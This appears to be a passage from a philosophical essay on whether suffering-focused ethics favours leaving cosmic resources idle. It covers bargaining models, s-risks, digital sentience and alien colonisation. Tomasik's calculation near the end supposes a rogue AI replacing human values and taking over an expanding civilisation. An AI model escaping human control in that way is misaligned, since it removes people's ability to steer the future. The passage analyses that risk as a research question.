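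The straight line depends on every unit producing the same amount of suffering. If ten of the expansionist's units instead produced 0.15 each and the other 90 produced about 0.0056 each, the total would still be 2, but leaving the ten worst units idle would remove three-quarters of it. If cosmic suffering were that concentrated, and somebody could tell in advance where it would occur, the first few units left idle would matter far more than the rest. Nobody knows whether suffering would be that concentrated. No region of space seems worse by nature, but different owners could use similar regions very differently.

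### Keeping idle resources idle

The model also assumes that an idle unit stays idle. If the expansionist might claim it later, giving it up is worth *g* × *s* instead of *s*, where *g* is the probability that the unit stays out of use for good.

A third party could make things worse. Suppose that anybody who takes the unit produces an amount *t* of suffering with it. The gain from the expansionist's restraint is then

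*s* − (1 − *g*) × *t*

which can be negative. If *s* is 0.02, *t* is 0.05 and the unit has only a 40% chance of staying idle, the restraint causes an expected loss of 0.01. A suffering-focused party in that position should prefer that the expansionist keep the unit. The Center for Reducing Suffering notes that nobody knows whether a civilisation from Earth would use astronomical resources in ways that produce more suffering than another civilisation would, so *t* could be higher or lower than *s*.

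Unused resources may be easier to protect in space than on Earth. Forethought suggests that solar systems may be easier to defend than to attack, or that first arrivals may have some other lasting advantage, in which case the first wave of probes could hold nearly all the available resources permanently. A party that reached a galaxy first could then keep it unused just by guarding it, but someone else would probably claim any galaxy left unguarded.

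Guarding takes resources too. If it takes 1% of whatever is guarded, protecting 50 units takes half a unit, and protecting a billion galaxies takes ten million galaxies. So the claim that a suffering-focused party needs few resources for its own use applies better to research than to guarding, because the resources needed for guarding grow with the party's territory. The guards would also have to keep the same goals for billions of years. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, doubts that anyone could reliably preserve the goals of minds that keep learning and changing for so long.

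A party might want territory for other reasons, such as rescuing beings who already suffer there or keeping out a worse civilisation, and units after the first could still serve those purposes.

### When happiness counts too

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016), most suffering-focused views are pluralistic, meaning that people who hold them think other things matter too. The weak view, with its exchange rate *k*, is the simplest example.

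Let each unit that the expansionist uses produce 1 of happiness along with its 0.02 of suffering. On the weak view it is worth 1 − 0.02*k*, which is zero when *k* is 50. Suppose too that the suffering-focused party could run its own units more carefully, with the same happiness and only 0.001 of suffering. Leaving the research aside, one unit then has these values:

| Change | Strong view | Weak view, *k* = 10 | Weak view, *k* = 100 |
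|---|---|---|---|
| The expansionist uses a new unit | −0.02 | +0.80 | −1.00 |
| The suffering-focused party receives a new unit | 0 | +0.99 | +0.90 |
| A unit moves from the expansionist to idleness | +0.02 | −0.80 | +1.00 |

Someone with an exchange rate of 10 would rather the expansionist use a star than leave it idle, though they would prefer more careful use. Someone with an exchange rate of 100 wants the expansionist to stop, but they don't want an empty universe, because they think their own careful use is better than none. This person always wants more resources for themselves and always wants the expansionist to use less. Only strong and minimalist views, and weak views whose holders could not meet their own standard if they tried, combine modest needs with unlimited objections to others' use.

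MacAskill (2025) estimates in *Better Futures* that someone uncertain between moral views should give bads like suffering about 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods like happiness. On the numbers above, those weights make an expansionist's unit worth between 0.80 and 0.92. This fits MacAskill's tentative preference for making good futures better over working on s-risks, the risks of astronomical suffering. But the 0.02 used for *s* is invented. If *s* were 0.2, the unit would be worth +0.2 at a weight of 4 and −1 at a weight of 10, so whether its value is positive again depends on the forecast.

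### Bounded and unbounded values

Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill sort moral views differently in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*. A view is bounded above if no possible world could exceed some fixed amount of positive value, and bounded below if there is a limit to how bad a world could be. They also distinguish bounded views by how they combine goods and bads. Let G and B be the amounts of goods and bads, and let *f* be a curve that rises towards a ceiling as goods increase and falls as bads increase. If goods and bads are summed separately, the world's value is *f*(G) + *f*(−B), whereas if they are summed jointly, bads are subtracted from goods before *f* is applied, which gives *f*(G − B).

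Moorhouse and MacAskill think any meaningful lower bound is implausible, so the disvalue of suffering should probably have no limit. On a view that sums separately, a world close to the lower bound can hardly get worse, so it would be worth adding an arbitrarily vast amount of suffering for a small amount of happiness. If the view sums jointly instead, then in such a world it would be worth taking a coin toss between vastly more suffering and just enough happiness to make up for the suffering already there.

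Under strong negative utilitarianism, value can fall without limit but cannot rise above zero. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Minimalist Axiologies* (2024) sums up minimalist views in general as "the less this, the better", and there cannot be less than none. Moorhouse and MacAskill reach the strong view by starting with a view that is bounded above but not below and lowering the upper bound step by step. They say that in the limit the view approximates strict negative utilitarianism.

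That is true only if one sums happiness and suffering separately. If the ceiling is lowered to zero in a world with 200 units of happiness and 100 of suffering, separate sums make the happiness worth nothing and still count the suffering in full, so the world is worth −100. With joint sums, the happiness cancels the suffering before the ceiling applies, so the world is worth zero, the same as an empty one. Every strong negative utilitarian objects to the one-victim galaxy, but a person who summed jointly under a ceiling of zero would not. The view that Moorhouse and MacAskill start from in that passage sums jointly, so lowering its ceiling to zero does not produce strong negative utilitarianism.

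Weak negative utilitarianism places no upper or lower limit on value. It is linear, and it gives the same result whether the sums are separate or joint.

Lexical views do not fit the scheme, because Moorhouse and MacAskill consider only views that satisfy continuity, which says that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be a happy galaxy, B an empty one and C a galaxy of agony. On a lexical view that gives any chance of agony precedence, every gamble that includes C is worse than B, and the certainty of A is better than B, so no gamble is exactly as good as B. One can still use the two-party model by keeping separate scores for suffering and happiness, and looking at happiness only when suffering is tied. An expansionist's unit then changes the suffering score by −*s*, and nothing else matters unless *s* is exactly zero. For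 a lexical threshold view, *s* has to measure only the suffering beyond the threshold, so a person with this view might welcome expansion if it were certain to cause no such suffering.

Forethought's scale, with extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, is also a problem for the strong view. To a strong negative utilitarian, the best feasible future contains as little suffering as possible, and extinction may be close to that. If the two are equally good, they can't be the two ends of a scale. If they differ because animals might go on suffering after humans died out, the scale would measure how much people could reduce animal suffering. A scale with full use of the resources by the expansionist at one end and no use at the other avoids the problem.

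The scheme leaves out who uses the resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how the *maximum achievable* value varies with the resources that a civilisation controls. For a strong negative utilitarian, that maximum is zero whether the civilisation controls one galaxy or 20 billion, because the best use of unwanted resources is to leave them alone. By this measure, no view is easier to satisfy. But when somebody else controls the resources, value falls by *s* with every unit. A negotiator who considered only the maximum would offer such a party a small share and wrongly expect it to be satisfied.

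Between the strong view and the weak one is a view that may be common among people who have never heard of either. Its holder values happiness, but with sharply diminishing returns, and minds every unit of suffering equally. Combine the satiable curve from the earlier ten-unit example with a cost of 2 points of suffering per unit:

| Units in use | Value of the goods | Cost of the suffering | Total |
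|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 2 | 88 |
| 2 | 99 | 4 | 95 |
| 10 | almost 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 50 | almost 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 | almost 100 | 200 | −100 |

The returns are positive for the first two units and negative from the third onwards. By 50 units, the civilisation is no better than an empty universe. Someone with these values would want people to settle a few places and then stop. They would agree with the expansionist about the first galaxy and with the negative utilitarian about most of the others.

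Moorhouse and MacAskill find such views extremely sensitive to small flaws. They imagine a civilisation spread over 10²² stars that devotes one part in 10²² of its resources, or one star system's worth, to something bad. On a view that sums goods and bads separately, weighs them equally, and reaches half its maximum with a utopia around one star, this would remove more than half of the achievable value.

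This makes one of Forethought's later conclusions look too optimistic. *Convergence and Compromise* argues that if people could prevent threats, trade would produce a mostly great future on every kind of view except the linear ones. But one part in 10²² could easily go wrong without any threats. For people who sum separately, trade would also have to remove almost all the suffering that expansion causes by accident.

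### Small shares and direct opposition

Bostrom and colleagues' argument for generosity in a very rich world seems as if it should help a suffering-focused minority. They call the aim epsilon-magnanimity, after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity, and illustrate it with a planner who cares mostly about consumers who want meat and only slightly about animals. In a poor economy, this planner allows factory farming because it makes meat cheaper. As the economy grows, the cost of banning it becomes trivial compared with everything else people have, and eventually even the slightest concern for animals is enough to justify a ban. A planner with no concern for animals would never reach that point.

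The argument covers only values that are satiable, have a little support, face no direct opposition, and compete with stronger values only because resources are scarce.

A demand for restraint is not satiable, because it is met only in proportion to the share of resources left unused. If the expansionist leaves one galaxy in a hundred idle, that is generous by the standard of epsilon-magnanimity, but the strong negative utilitarian gets only 1% of what they wanted.

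The demand meets direct opposition, though this is less obvious. One side wants the resources used and the other wants them left unused, so growth cannot settle the dispute. The expansionist might say that it has nothing against idle galaxies as such and only needs the room. But if scarcity were the whole problem, a larger supply would ease it, as a richer economy eases the planner's choice about meat. If the supply doubles to 200 units, an expansionist that wants to use everything will use all 200 and produce 4 units of suffering instead of 2, which leaves the suffering-focused party worse off.

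Safeguards that sacrifice little happiness are more promising. A binding rule might cut *s* by 90%, to 0.002, while reducing the happiness the expansionist could produce by 3%. Total suffering would fall from 2 to 0.2. The expansionist would have to give up 90 of its 100 units to achieve the same reduction through restraint alone. Anyone demanding the rule is therefore asking for a small share, and an expansionist that objects only to the lost happiness is not directly opposed to the rule.

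Some safeguards would require no generosity. A classical utilitarian expansionist also dislikes suffering, so it would choose any rule that reduced suffering by more than it reduced happiness. Here, the rule removes 0.018 of suffering per unit, so such an expansionist would accept a loss of up to 1.8%. Epsilon-magnanimity matters for rules that require a somewhat larger loss, and for expansionists who pursue something other than welfare.

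Whether the objection is only about the resources required depends on what the suffering is for. Tomasik describes a robotics company that trains its machines with an effective but painful learning algorithm. The company would presumably accept a painless method that worked as well. He also describes deep ecologists who want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering. They would oppose a rule against predation even if it took no resources, because it would remove part of what they value, although Tomasik thinks some of them might accept lifelike robot animals. The same demand to reduce suffering can therefore pass the test of no direct opposition with the company but fail it with the ecologists.

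Bostrom and colleagues list the prevention of "mind crime" as an aim of its own, rather than leaving it to generosity. Mind crime is their term for computations that are wrong in themselves, for instance because they create sentient minds and mistreat them. They worry that enormous amounts of such suffering could take few resources to produce and be hard for anybody outside the computer to notice. A society that accepted this aim would give a suffering-focused party much of what it wants, and its reasons would not depend on how easily that party is satisfied.

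Safeguards also leave the harm, as the party judges it, proportional to the resources the expansionist uses. With *s* at 0.002, the harm is a tenth as large, but each unit used still adds as much harm as the one before, and the party would still prefer an empty universe.

### Whether modest needs make a party cautious

Tomasik gives a different reason for expecting suffering-focused people to be good at compromise. He writes that negative utilitarians want some computing power to work out how to reduce suffering but do not need vast amounts, because they are not trying to fill the cosmos with anything. He lists them among the risk-averse value systems, along with egoists who want one immortal copy of themselves, or perhaps five or ten for backup. Risk-averse parties like certainty, so they should be willing to give something up for a guaranteed share instead of fighting for everything.

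This is right for the computing power, because a party that needs one unit for research should much prefer one unit for certain to a 1% chance of all 100.

Suppose the two parties fight, and the suffering-focused party has a 1% chance of winning all 100 units of resources and leaving them idle. If the expansionist would cause 2 units of suffering by using everything, expected suffering is 99% of 2, or 1.98. If they instead agree that the suffering-focused party gets one unit for certain, and it leaves that unit idle, the expansionist uses the other 99 and total suffering is still 1.98, so the certainty gains the party nothing. If the party uses its unit for research that reduces suffering, the total falls to 1.88, and that improvement is the only gain from the settlement. Tomasik's point therefore holds for 5% of the suffering in this example, and that percentage depends entirely on how useful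 the research is.

Strong negative utilitarians value gambles very differently from people with ordinary risk aversion. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes two great powers that each have an even chance of ending up with 10,000 units of resources or with 1. Both care about orders of magnitude, so going from 10 units to 100 is as good as going from 100 to 1,000. Each would value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, so both gain from an even split, which gives each about 5,000. A strong negative utilitarian facing the same gamble over units to keep idle would value it at about 5,000 and so gain nothing from the split. In deals about risk, such a person is more like the party that values resources linearly and sells insurance than the cautious party that buys it.

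Some suffering-focused people may also be cautious because they think that twice as much suffering is more than twice as bad. They would then prefer one unit of suffering for certain to a coin toss between zero and two units. If badness is the square of suffering, for example, the certain outcome has a badness of 1 and the coin toss has an average badness of 2. But this is a further moral judgement about the worst outcomes, and needing only a little computing power does not support it.

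Mistaking modest needs for general satiability could also lead to a wrong forecast of who ends up with which resources. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* predicts that people with quickly satisfied preferences will trade away most of their resources to people whose preferences are linear in resources. An egoist might sell a spare galaxy for very little. But a strong negative utilitarian who sells a galaxy to an expansionist adds *s* to the world's suffering for each unit sold, so they should refuse any price that does not prevent at least as much suffering elsewhere.

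### The neighbour of a factory

Tomasik compares computations that cause suffering as a by-product to pollution. This comparison explains the party's odd mixture of preferences better than the idea that it has a small appetite for resources. Someone who lives downwind of a coal-burning factory might need a little coal to heat their house and have no use for more. But every ton the factory burns makes their air worse, so they have a stake in all the coal in the district. Owning a mine would help them only because they could leave the coal in the ground. Forethought gives a similar example of people who buy Amazonian land to save it from deforestation. A filter on the factory's chimney, like a safeguard on computation, might prevent most of the pollution that closing the factory would, so the neighbour and the factory's owner could bargain over installing one.

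The suffering-focused party is in some ways harder to satisfy than this neighbour. The neighbour can move away, since smoke thins out with distance, but the party cares about agony ten million light years away as much as agony next door. The neighbour might also accept money and go on breathing the smoke. A strong negative utilitarian who already has enough computing power would spend the money only on reducing suffering, so any compensation must eventually take that form.

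The suffering-focused party would also be agreeing to harm that falls on others. A neighbour who accepts a payment agrees to bear the harm himself, but the beings who would suffer in an expansionist's galaxies cannot take part in a deal because they do not exist yet. The party's consent is at best a substitute for theirs.

An idle galaxy, like clean air, is what economists call non-excludable. Forethought describes moral public goods, such as an end to factory farming, which many people value for moral reasons. These goods benefit everyone who wants them, whoever pays. If one suffering-focused group buys restraint from an expansionist, every other such group gets the same benefit without paying. Each group has a reason to wait for the others to pay, so together they may buy less restraint than they would all like.

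All of this assumes that the expansionist causes more suffering than it relieves. If it used its units to relieve more suffering than it caused, *s* would be negative and the signs would reverse. A strong negative utilitarian would then want the expansionist to have every star it could reach.

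## Whether expansion would cause more suffering than it prevents

Nobody can measure in advance whether an expanding civilisation would relieve more suffering than it caused. People who have tried to estimate this list the ways a large civilisation might add or remove suffering, then judge which effects are more likely and which are larger. The answer depends heavily on whether computers can suffer and on who would settle space if people from Earth did not.

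### Where the suffering might come from

An s-risk is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond all suffering on Earth so far. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts these risks by cause. An incidental s-risk arises when suffering is a by-product of something else that people want. The demand for cheap meat causes farm animals to suffer in this way, but factory farming itself is too small to qualify, because Baumann requires suffering several orders of magnitude greater than today's total. An agential s-risk arises when somebody wants to cause harm, out of sadism, hatred or a desire for revenge. A natural s-risk, such as wild animals suffering on a great many planets, involves no powerful agent.

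A civilisation as large as the 10²¹-person galaxy described earlier could contain suffering on that scale even if only one person in a million were badly off. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, does not count this as an s-risk, because he treats suffering as astronomical only if lives are, on the whole, vastly worse than they would otherwise have been. That definition suits someone who thinks that happy lives make up for unhappy ones, but a negative utilitarian needs Baumann's definition, because other people's happiness does not make the unlucky few any less badly off.

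In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), Brian Tomasik starts with wild animals, most of which die painfully soon after birth. Settlers might take them to other planets by terraforming (making a planet fit for life from Earth), or might scatter capsules of simple organisms that could grow into whole ecosystems. Even a small chance of this matters because there are so many planets. A one-in-a-million chance of putting wildlife like ours on a million planets adds as much expected suffering as there is in all of nature on Earth. Tomasik doubts that terraforming will be the main problem, though, because it would take thousands of years, and he expects human-level machine intelligence, which wouldn't need breathable air, within a few hundred at most.

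A civilisation could simulate far more animals on computers than could live on planets, because few planets can support life but almost any could be turned into computers. Tomasik imagines researchers who repeatedly simulate evolution on other planets to learn what aliens are like. If the simulated creatures can feel, each run would add suffering from parasites, predators and the starvation of young animals. Other simulations might serve to test theories of psychology, or to entertain. Baumann points out that crowds once enjoyed gladiator fights, and that violent video games have no victims only because their characters feel nothing. Planners in a war might also simulate thousands of possible battles, and the detail needed for accuracy might be enough to make the simulated fighters suffer.

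Ordinary working software could be a bigger problem than any of these, because every advanced civilisation would need it. Many machine-learning systems learn from rewards and penalties. Evolution gave animals pain as well as pleasure, which Baumann takes as a hint that learning may work better with negative signals. If sufficiently complex systems feel these penalties, the programs that run mines, factories and spacecraft might suffer without anybody intending it. Tomasik calls such programs suffering subroutines and thinks that almost any AI might run them, whatever its goals. Even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would need scientists, engineers and maintenance robots, and would have less reason than people do to care how they felt.

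Conflict could also add suffering. Wars encourage hatred and sadism, and may lead one side to create suffering as a threat. Distance makes conflict harder to prevent. Gottlieb cites an estimate by Kevin Kohler, based on the Roman, Mongol, British and Russian empires, that a government can hold together only if a message can cross its territory in about three months and an army in about six. The nearest star is 4.2 light years away, so by this estimate even two neighbouring stars could not share a government. The political scientist Daniel Deudney expects settlers to drift apart in their values and eventually in their biology, while technology for deflecting asteroids would let them throw asteroids at one another. Gottlieb takes this seriously but points out that people will probably alter their bodies and build dangerous machines even if they stay on Earth. Kohler's estimate also comes from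 empires run by mortal humans. Machines that copied their goals faithfully might keep the peace without a government, though they might also keep a war going for just as long.

All of these causes together may turn out to be minor. Baumann compares today's forecasters to medieval scholars, who could hardly have anticipated the atomic bomb. Tomasik expects surprises to increase suffering more often than they reduce it, because a discovery that gives people more power usually lets them create more minds, and most people favour creating more. He allows for exceptions, such as a discovery that some common physical process involves suffering, since people would probably alter the process if they could do so easily. He thinks there is perhaps a 10% chance that, after enough reflection, he would come to see suffering in large parts of the physical world.

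### Tomasik's estimate and what it leaves out

Tomasik estimates a roughly 70% chance that space colonisation by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it reduces. This is a personal judgement, not the result of a model. The estimate covers only suffering, so someone who values happiness could accept it and still welcome colonisation. It also leaves out compromise, through which people worried about suffering might persuade expansionists to adopt safeguards.

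The 70% figure doesn't measure how much suffering colonisation would add or remove, which a strong negative utilitarian needs to know as much as the probability. Suppose that colonisation adds 1 unit of suffering if it goes badly and removes 1 if it goes well. The expected change is (0.7 × 1) − (0.3 × 1), or 0.4 units added. If it instead removes 3 units when it goes well, the expected change is (0.7 × 1) − (0.3 × 3), or 0.2 units removed, so colonisation would reduce suffering on average even though it would probably increase it.

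A comparison of energy supplies suggests instead that expansion would cause much more suffering than it prevents. Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Suppose a civilisation rescues every suffering animal on a planet like ours and then uses the star's entire output for computing. It will have reduced suffering only if its computers produce less than one two-billionth as much suffering per unit of energy as the animals did per unit of sunlight reaching the planet. Tomasik makes the same argument without the figures. He would expect colonisation to increase total suffering even if every planet in reach were full of suffering animals and the settlers were determined to help them, unless the new computations contained extremely little suffering.

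A civilisation could in principle meet that standard by running only happy minds and unfeeling machines. Tomasik, in *Omelas and Space Colonization*, replies that nobody can reduce the risk to zero. He compares colonisation to Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a joyful city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child locked in a dark room. He argues that readers who would walk away from Omelas should also hesitate to colonise space, because any real future will contain far more suffering per happy person than the city does. One objection is that the child's misery is certain, whereas suffering in space is only a risk. Tomasik answers that the people of Omelas do not want the child to suffer either, but cannot have their paradise without it. The comparison is convincing for someone who refuses to weigh agony against happiness, but it mostly leaves everyone else with the question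 of how much suffering to expect.

### Whether computers can suffer

The energy comparison matters little if no program can feel anything, and there is no agreed test for whether one can. A chatbot's description of its own distress is weak evidence, because chatbots learn from text in which people describe theirs. Researchers can check whether a system has the features that a theory of consciousness requires, but different theories require different features.

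In *Darwinian Hellworlds and Cosmic Rescue Missions*, David Pearce (2025) rejects the possibility of digital suffering outright, calling digital computers zombies. A person who stubs a toe while listening to music has one experience that contains both the pain and the sound. Philosophers call this phenomenal binding, and Pearce thinks it depends on quantum effects. Ordinary computers work only because those effects become negligible, so on his account no program could have a unified experience, however intelligent it became. He describes his proposal for how neurons achieve binding as a testable conjecture. His view is a minority position, since most theories of consciousness do not require quantum effects.

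In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz think digital sentience is not unlikely. If it is possible, they expect digital minds created as tools could greatly outnumber their creators.

Doubt about digital suffering cannot reverse the comparison by itself unless one is almost certain that computers feel nothing. Someone who gives Pearce's position a 90% chance of being right should multiply the expected suffering in computers by one-tenth, which hardly matters when a star gives out two billion times as much energy as a planet like Earth receives. A negative utilitarian who goes by expected value has no simple way to avoid this conclusion, though many people distrust arguments that rest on a small probability of an enormous amount.

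If Pearce is right, most of the causes of suffering that worry Tomasik disappear. Settlers could still spread wild animals, and living people could still fight wars. But machines that expanded without bringing animals would add no suffering, and they could help any animals they found.

### Reasons to expect less suffering

Gottlieb's optimism starts from the observation that most people who cause suffering do not want it. They want cheap food or some other good, and the easiest way to get it happens to involve suffering. Better technology, such as meat grown from cells, could supply the same good without the suffering. Space settlement could speed up the switch, because nobody will want to raise cows in a space colony.

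It is reasonable to expect growing moral concern to reduce the suffering caused by farming, but history gives this limited support. Somebody who expected it in 1921 would have been badly wrong, because factory farming was about to expand enormously. People may find it even harder to sympathise with artificial minds than with chickens, so a civilisation could stop mistreating animals and still mistreat software minds on a larger scale.

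Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that future agents may share the values we would have after long reflection, or may care about things we regard as neutral, such as paperclips. Very few possible goals are the exact opposite of ours, so agents who value suffering for its own sake should be rare. Far more agents will therefore use their power to create happy minds than miserable ones. Minds designed to be happy or miserable should also feel much more happiness or misery, per unit of resources, than software that was built for other work and happens to have feelings. The happiness that agents create on purpose could then outweigh the software's suffering, even if most agents did not care what the software felt.

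Because that argument concerns the balance of happiness and suffering, it gives classical utilitarians a reason for hope but strong negative utilitarians almost none. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept this, and conclude that colonisation has positive expected value on most views that rank outcomes by welfare, but negative expected value on strongly suffering-focused views if the universe is otherwise empty.

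It is uncertain whether expansion would create more happiness than suffering. One extrapolation from today's humans, farm animals and wild animals gave a positive total when each animal was weighted by its number of neurons, but a negative total when weighted by the square root of that number. The second method gives small animals far more weight relative to humans. An insect with 100,000 neurons counts for about 1/860,000 of a human under the first method and about 1/930 under the second. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) argues more generally that people may be largely or completely ignorant of whether the long-term future has positive net value. They could still forecast suffering alone fairly confidently, since more minds could easily mean more of both happiness and suffering.

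Brauner and Grosse-Holz find little value in the option of leaving the decision about expansion to wiser descendants. Those descendants may understand better what settlement would be like, and they can refrain if it looks bad. But only descendants with good values and good coordination would use the option, and they would probably settle space fairly humanely anyway. Indifferent or malicious agents are likely to control the worst futures, and they would not refrain from expanding. In a model where the future's value had a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, the option was worth only 0.07.

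A more specific worry is that the civilisations that spread fastest through space will squeeze out those that care about anything else. Carl Shulman, whose point Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite, argues that caring about other things would barely slow an expanding civilisation. If one civilisation wants happy lives and its rival wants only to expand, the first can send out its probes just as aggressively and start creating happy lives once no reachable place is left to claim. Its probes need only one extra instruction among the vast amount of data that any such probe must carry. If that instruction slows them by one part in a trillion, they will be a hundredth of a light year behind after the rival has travelled ten billion light years, which would matter less than random differences in the distances between stars.

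If reachable space were unlimited, the slower civilisation would eventually lose nearly everything because of its tiny delay. But the universe's expansion is accelerating, which ends the race long before that. Shulman also thinks computers could correct errors by comparing redundant copies of their instructions, so the goal of creating happy lives need not mutate as genes do while the civilisation spreads.

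An instruction to avoid causing suffering should add no more weight to a probe than an instruction to create happiness, so a civilisation with good safeguards would not have to lose the race. But Shulman's figure covers only instructions for what to do after the race. Some safeguards would have to apply during it, such as a ban on fast but painful methods of training the probes' software, and these might slow a civilisation by much more than one part in a trillion.

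Shulman has also argued that the best possible hardware could produce as much pleasure as pain from the same energy. Since more people want pleasure than pain, this would favour expansion on views that weigh pleasure against pain. Knutsson replies that Shulman ignores the cost and difficulty of making the hardware and software, and that a machine for producing pain might be cheaper or easier to build. Many people also want more from a good life than pleasure. If a good life must include friendship, knowledge and freedom as well, it may take far more resources than an equally bad one. The strong negative utilitarian can ignore this dispute, but on the weak view it affects whether an average star is worth settling.

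### Rescuing animals elsewhere

Expansion could still reduce total suffering if the universe already contains a great deal of it. Pearce proposes "cosmic rescue missions." On his website HedWeb, he suggests that self-copying probes could search for planets where animals suffer, then rewrite the animals' genes and redesign their ecosystems to end that suffering. Covering our galaxy would take millions or perhaps tens of millions of years. In his 2025 talk, Pearce called human space travel unrealistic and assigned the missions entirely to AI.

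Nobody knows whether other planets have suffering animals that expansion could rescue. Pearce argues that life may start easily, since it appeared early in Earth's history. Early life elsewhere would probably also need carbon and water, and a nervous system that signals pleasure and pain is an efficient way to steer an animal that moves around. If so, suffering may have evolved many times. But he admits that life on Earth may have needed a very unlikely series of accidents. No current instrument could detect a planet of suffering animals, so the lack of evidence does not rule them out. Baumann sees that lack of evidence as a worse sign for Pearce's project, and worries less about natural s-risks than about the other kinds.

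Tomasik likes the idea of rescue but doubts that it would outweigh the harm. Most alien life might be like bacteria or plants. Environmentalists would want to leave alien habitats alone, and other people might not want to spend the energy unless they were already going there to mine. A capsule that starts life on an empty planet is also much simpler than a machine that repairs an ecosystem. If Pearce is right about computers, his rescuers would also have to recognise suffering without ever having felt anything, and Pearce lists the physical signature of suffering among the open questions.

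Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that most of the expected benefit of colonisation comes from possibilities that nobody has thought of yet. People have repeatedly discovered that they care about more than they used to, so their descendants may find that the universe is already full of something bad that they can fix. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that this benefit could exceed the expected harm of colonisation even on suffering-focused views. The estimate assumes that future agents will spend 40 times as much on aims that we would share after reflection as on opposite aims. If the ratio is 10 to 1 and nothing else changes, the expected harm exceeds the benefit. The lower ratio is at least as plausible for a strong negative utilitarian, because many well-meaning agents would consider it helpful to fill a galaxy with more life.

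### Settling before somebody worse

If humans don't colonise space, another civilisation might. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider aliens and another intelligent species that might evolve on Earth after humans died out. They argue that people who are pessimistic about human colonisation should be even more pessimistic about colonisation by these others, because a civilisation descended from us is more likely to share our reflective values.

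Tomasik calculates how likely alien colonisation must be for human colonisation to reduce expected suffering. Suppose that, counting only suffering, colonisation guided by human values would have a value of −0.5 and colonisation by aliens would have a value of −1. Let P be the probability that aliens would eventually colonise if we did not. Settling first is better if −0.5 is greater than −1 × P, which requires P to be greater than 0.5.

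But human values might not stay in control. Competition could wear them away, or a rogue AI could replace them. Let Q be the probability of this, and suppose for now that the result would be as bad as alien colonisation. If Q is 0.5, a wave of settlement from Earth has an expected value of

0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.75

so settling first is better only if P is greater than 0.75. Tomasik thinks it hard to justify a probability that high, though he mentions an argument that it might be.

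Finally, a rogue AI might be better or worse than typical aliens, and aliens might lose control of their own AI. Let H be the value of a wave led by a rogue AI, which is zero or negative, and suppose that aliens are as likely as we are to lose control. With Q still at 0.5, settlement from Earth is better if

0.5 × H − 0.25 > P × (0.5 × H − 0.5)

Doubling both sides and dividing by H − 1, which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

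P > (H − 0.5) / (H − 1)

| Value of a rogue-AI wave (H) | Probability of aliens needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 |
| −1 | 0.75 |
| −2 | 0.83 |
| −10 | 0.95 |

The more harmful a rogue AI would be, the closer the required probability gets to 1. Earth and the aliens are equally likely to produce such an AI, so as its harm grows, it accounts for most of the harm from both waves and makes them nearly equally bad. The remaining advantage of staying at home is the chance that nobody comes.

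The result also depends on the other inputs. Let *h* be the harm of a wave guided by human values, which Tomasik set at 0.5, and let Q be the chance of losing control. If a rogue AI is exactly as bad as aliens, the required probability is Q + (1 − Q) × *h*. With a 10% chance of losing control and a harm of 0.1, it falls to 0.19. With an 80% chance of losing control and a harm of 0.5, it rises to 0.9. If humans would cause more suffering than aliens, *h* is greater than 1 and no probability is high enough.

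A suffering-focused party that settled space and kept its territory empty would have an *h* close to zero. The required probability would then be Q, the chance that the party loses control, plus a small amount to account for keeping guard. Such a party could therefore want to claim a galaxy that it would not want most other people to claim.

P also has to measure how much of the space that we would have settled would go to somebody worse if we stayed at home, not just whether aliens exist. The later a civilisation sets out, the fewer galaxies it can reach. At Ord's estimated loss of one part in five billion per year, a new civilisation that left Earth a billion years from now could reach roughly a fifth less than we could. A 90% chance of such a civilisation would therefore count as only about 0.72, just short of Tomasik's 0.75. Any territory that aliens would win whether or not we set out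 makes no difference.

Newer estimates of how common aliens are affect only this input, not the estimates of how compassionate the aliens would be or how easily a civilisation loses control of its machines. Models by Robin Hanson and Lukas Finnveden give a high probability that others would come, while arguments that planets like Earth are extremely rare give a low one. If P were 1, the calculation would reduce to whether settlers from Earth would cause less suffering than the aliens they displaced.

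There is hardly any evidence on that question. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* lists arguments on both sides and finds no in-depth work on it. Humans seem unusually compassionate among Earth's animals, but any species that builds spacecraft may have needed similar habits of parental care and trade. People are also likely to be biased in favour of their own species. Humans might even be worse in one respect, because they would tend to simulate minds like their own, which are more likely to be capable of suffering as we know it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz's argument from shared values is therefore weaker for a suffering-focused party than for others. Agents that share none of our values might create less happiness than our descendants would, but also less suffering.

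Tomasik adds that different civilisations may reason alike, so if humans decided not to settle space, aliens would be slightly more likely to decide the same. He considers this effect weak, but it would lower P and so count against settling first.

### How much space these uses need

Ajantaival (2022) imagines a civilisation with enough skill and concern to prevent all suffering on Earth. It could do more good by making sure that nobody used the rest of the reachable universe to create far more suffering, instead of aiming to end life on Earth. That would mean watching what others did with their resources and perhaps persuading or paying them to act differently. A suffering-focused party could therefore use space in four ways: for research, for rescue, for settling first, and for monitoring and influencing others.

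| Use | Resources needed | When more resources stop helping |
|---|---|---|
| Research | A fixed amount, since one discovery can serve every galaxy | When further work finds nothing new |
| Rescue | A small part of each galaxy where animals suffer | When no reachable planet needs help |
| Monitoring others | An amount that grows with the resources others use | When inspectors can already see everything that matters |
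| Settling before somebody worse | Enough to hold each star | When no worse civilisation can reach what remains |

Rescuing suffering animals beyond Earth might require very little space. HedWeb accepts that if Earth has the only suffering animals within reach, ending suffering here would effectively fulfil our responsibilities. If such animals are common, rescuers would want to visit every galaxy, but they would not need to own the stars. Self-replicating probes use very little material, so an expansionist could let them pass without giving up much.

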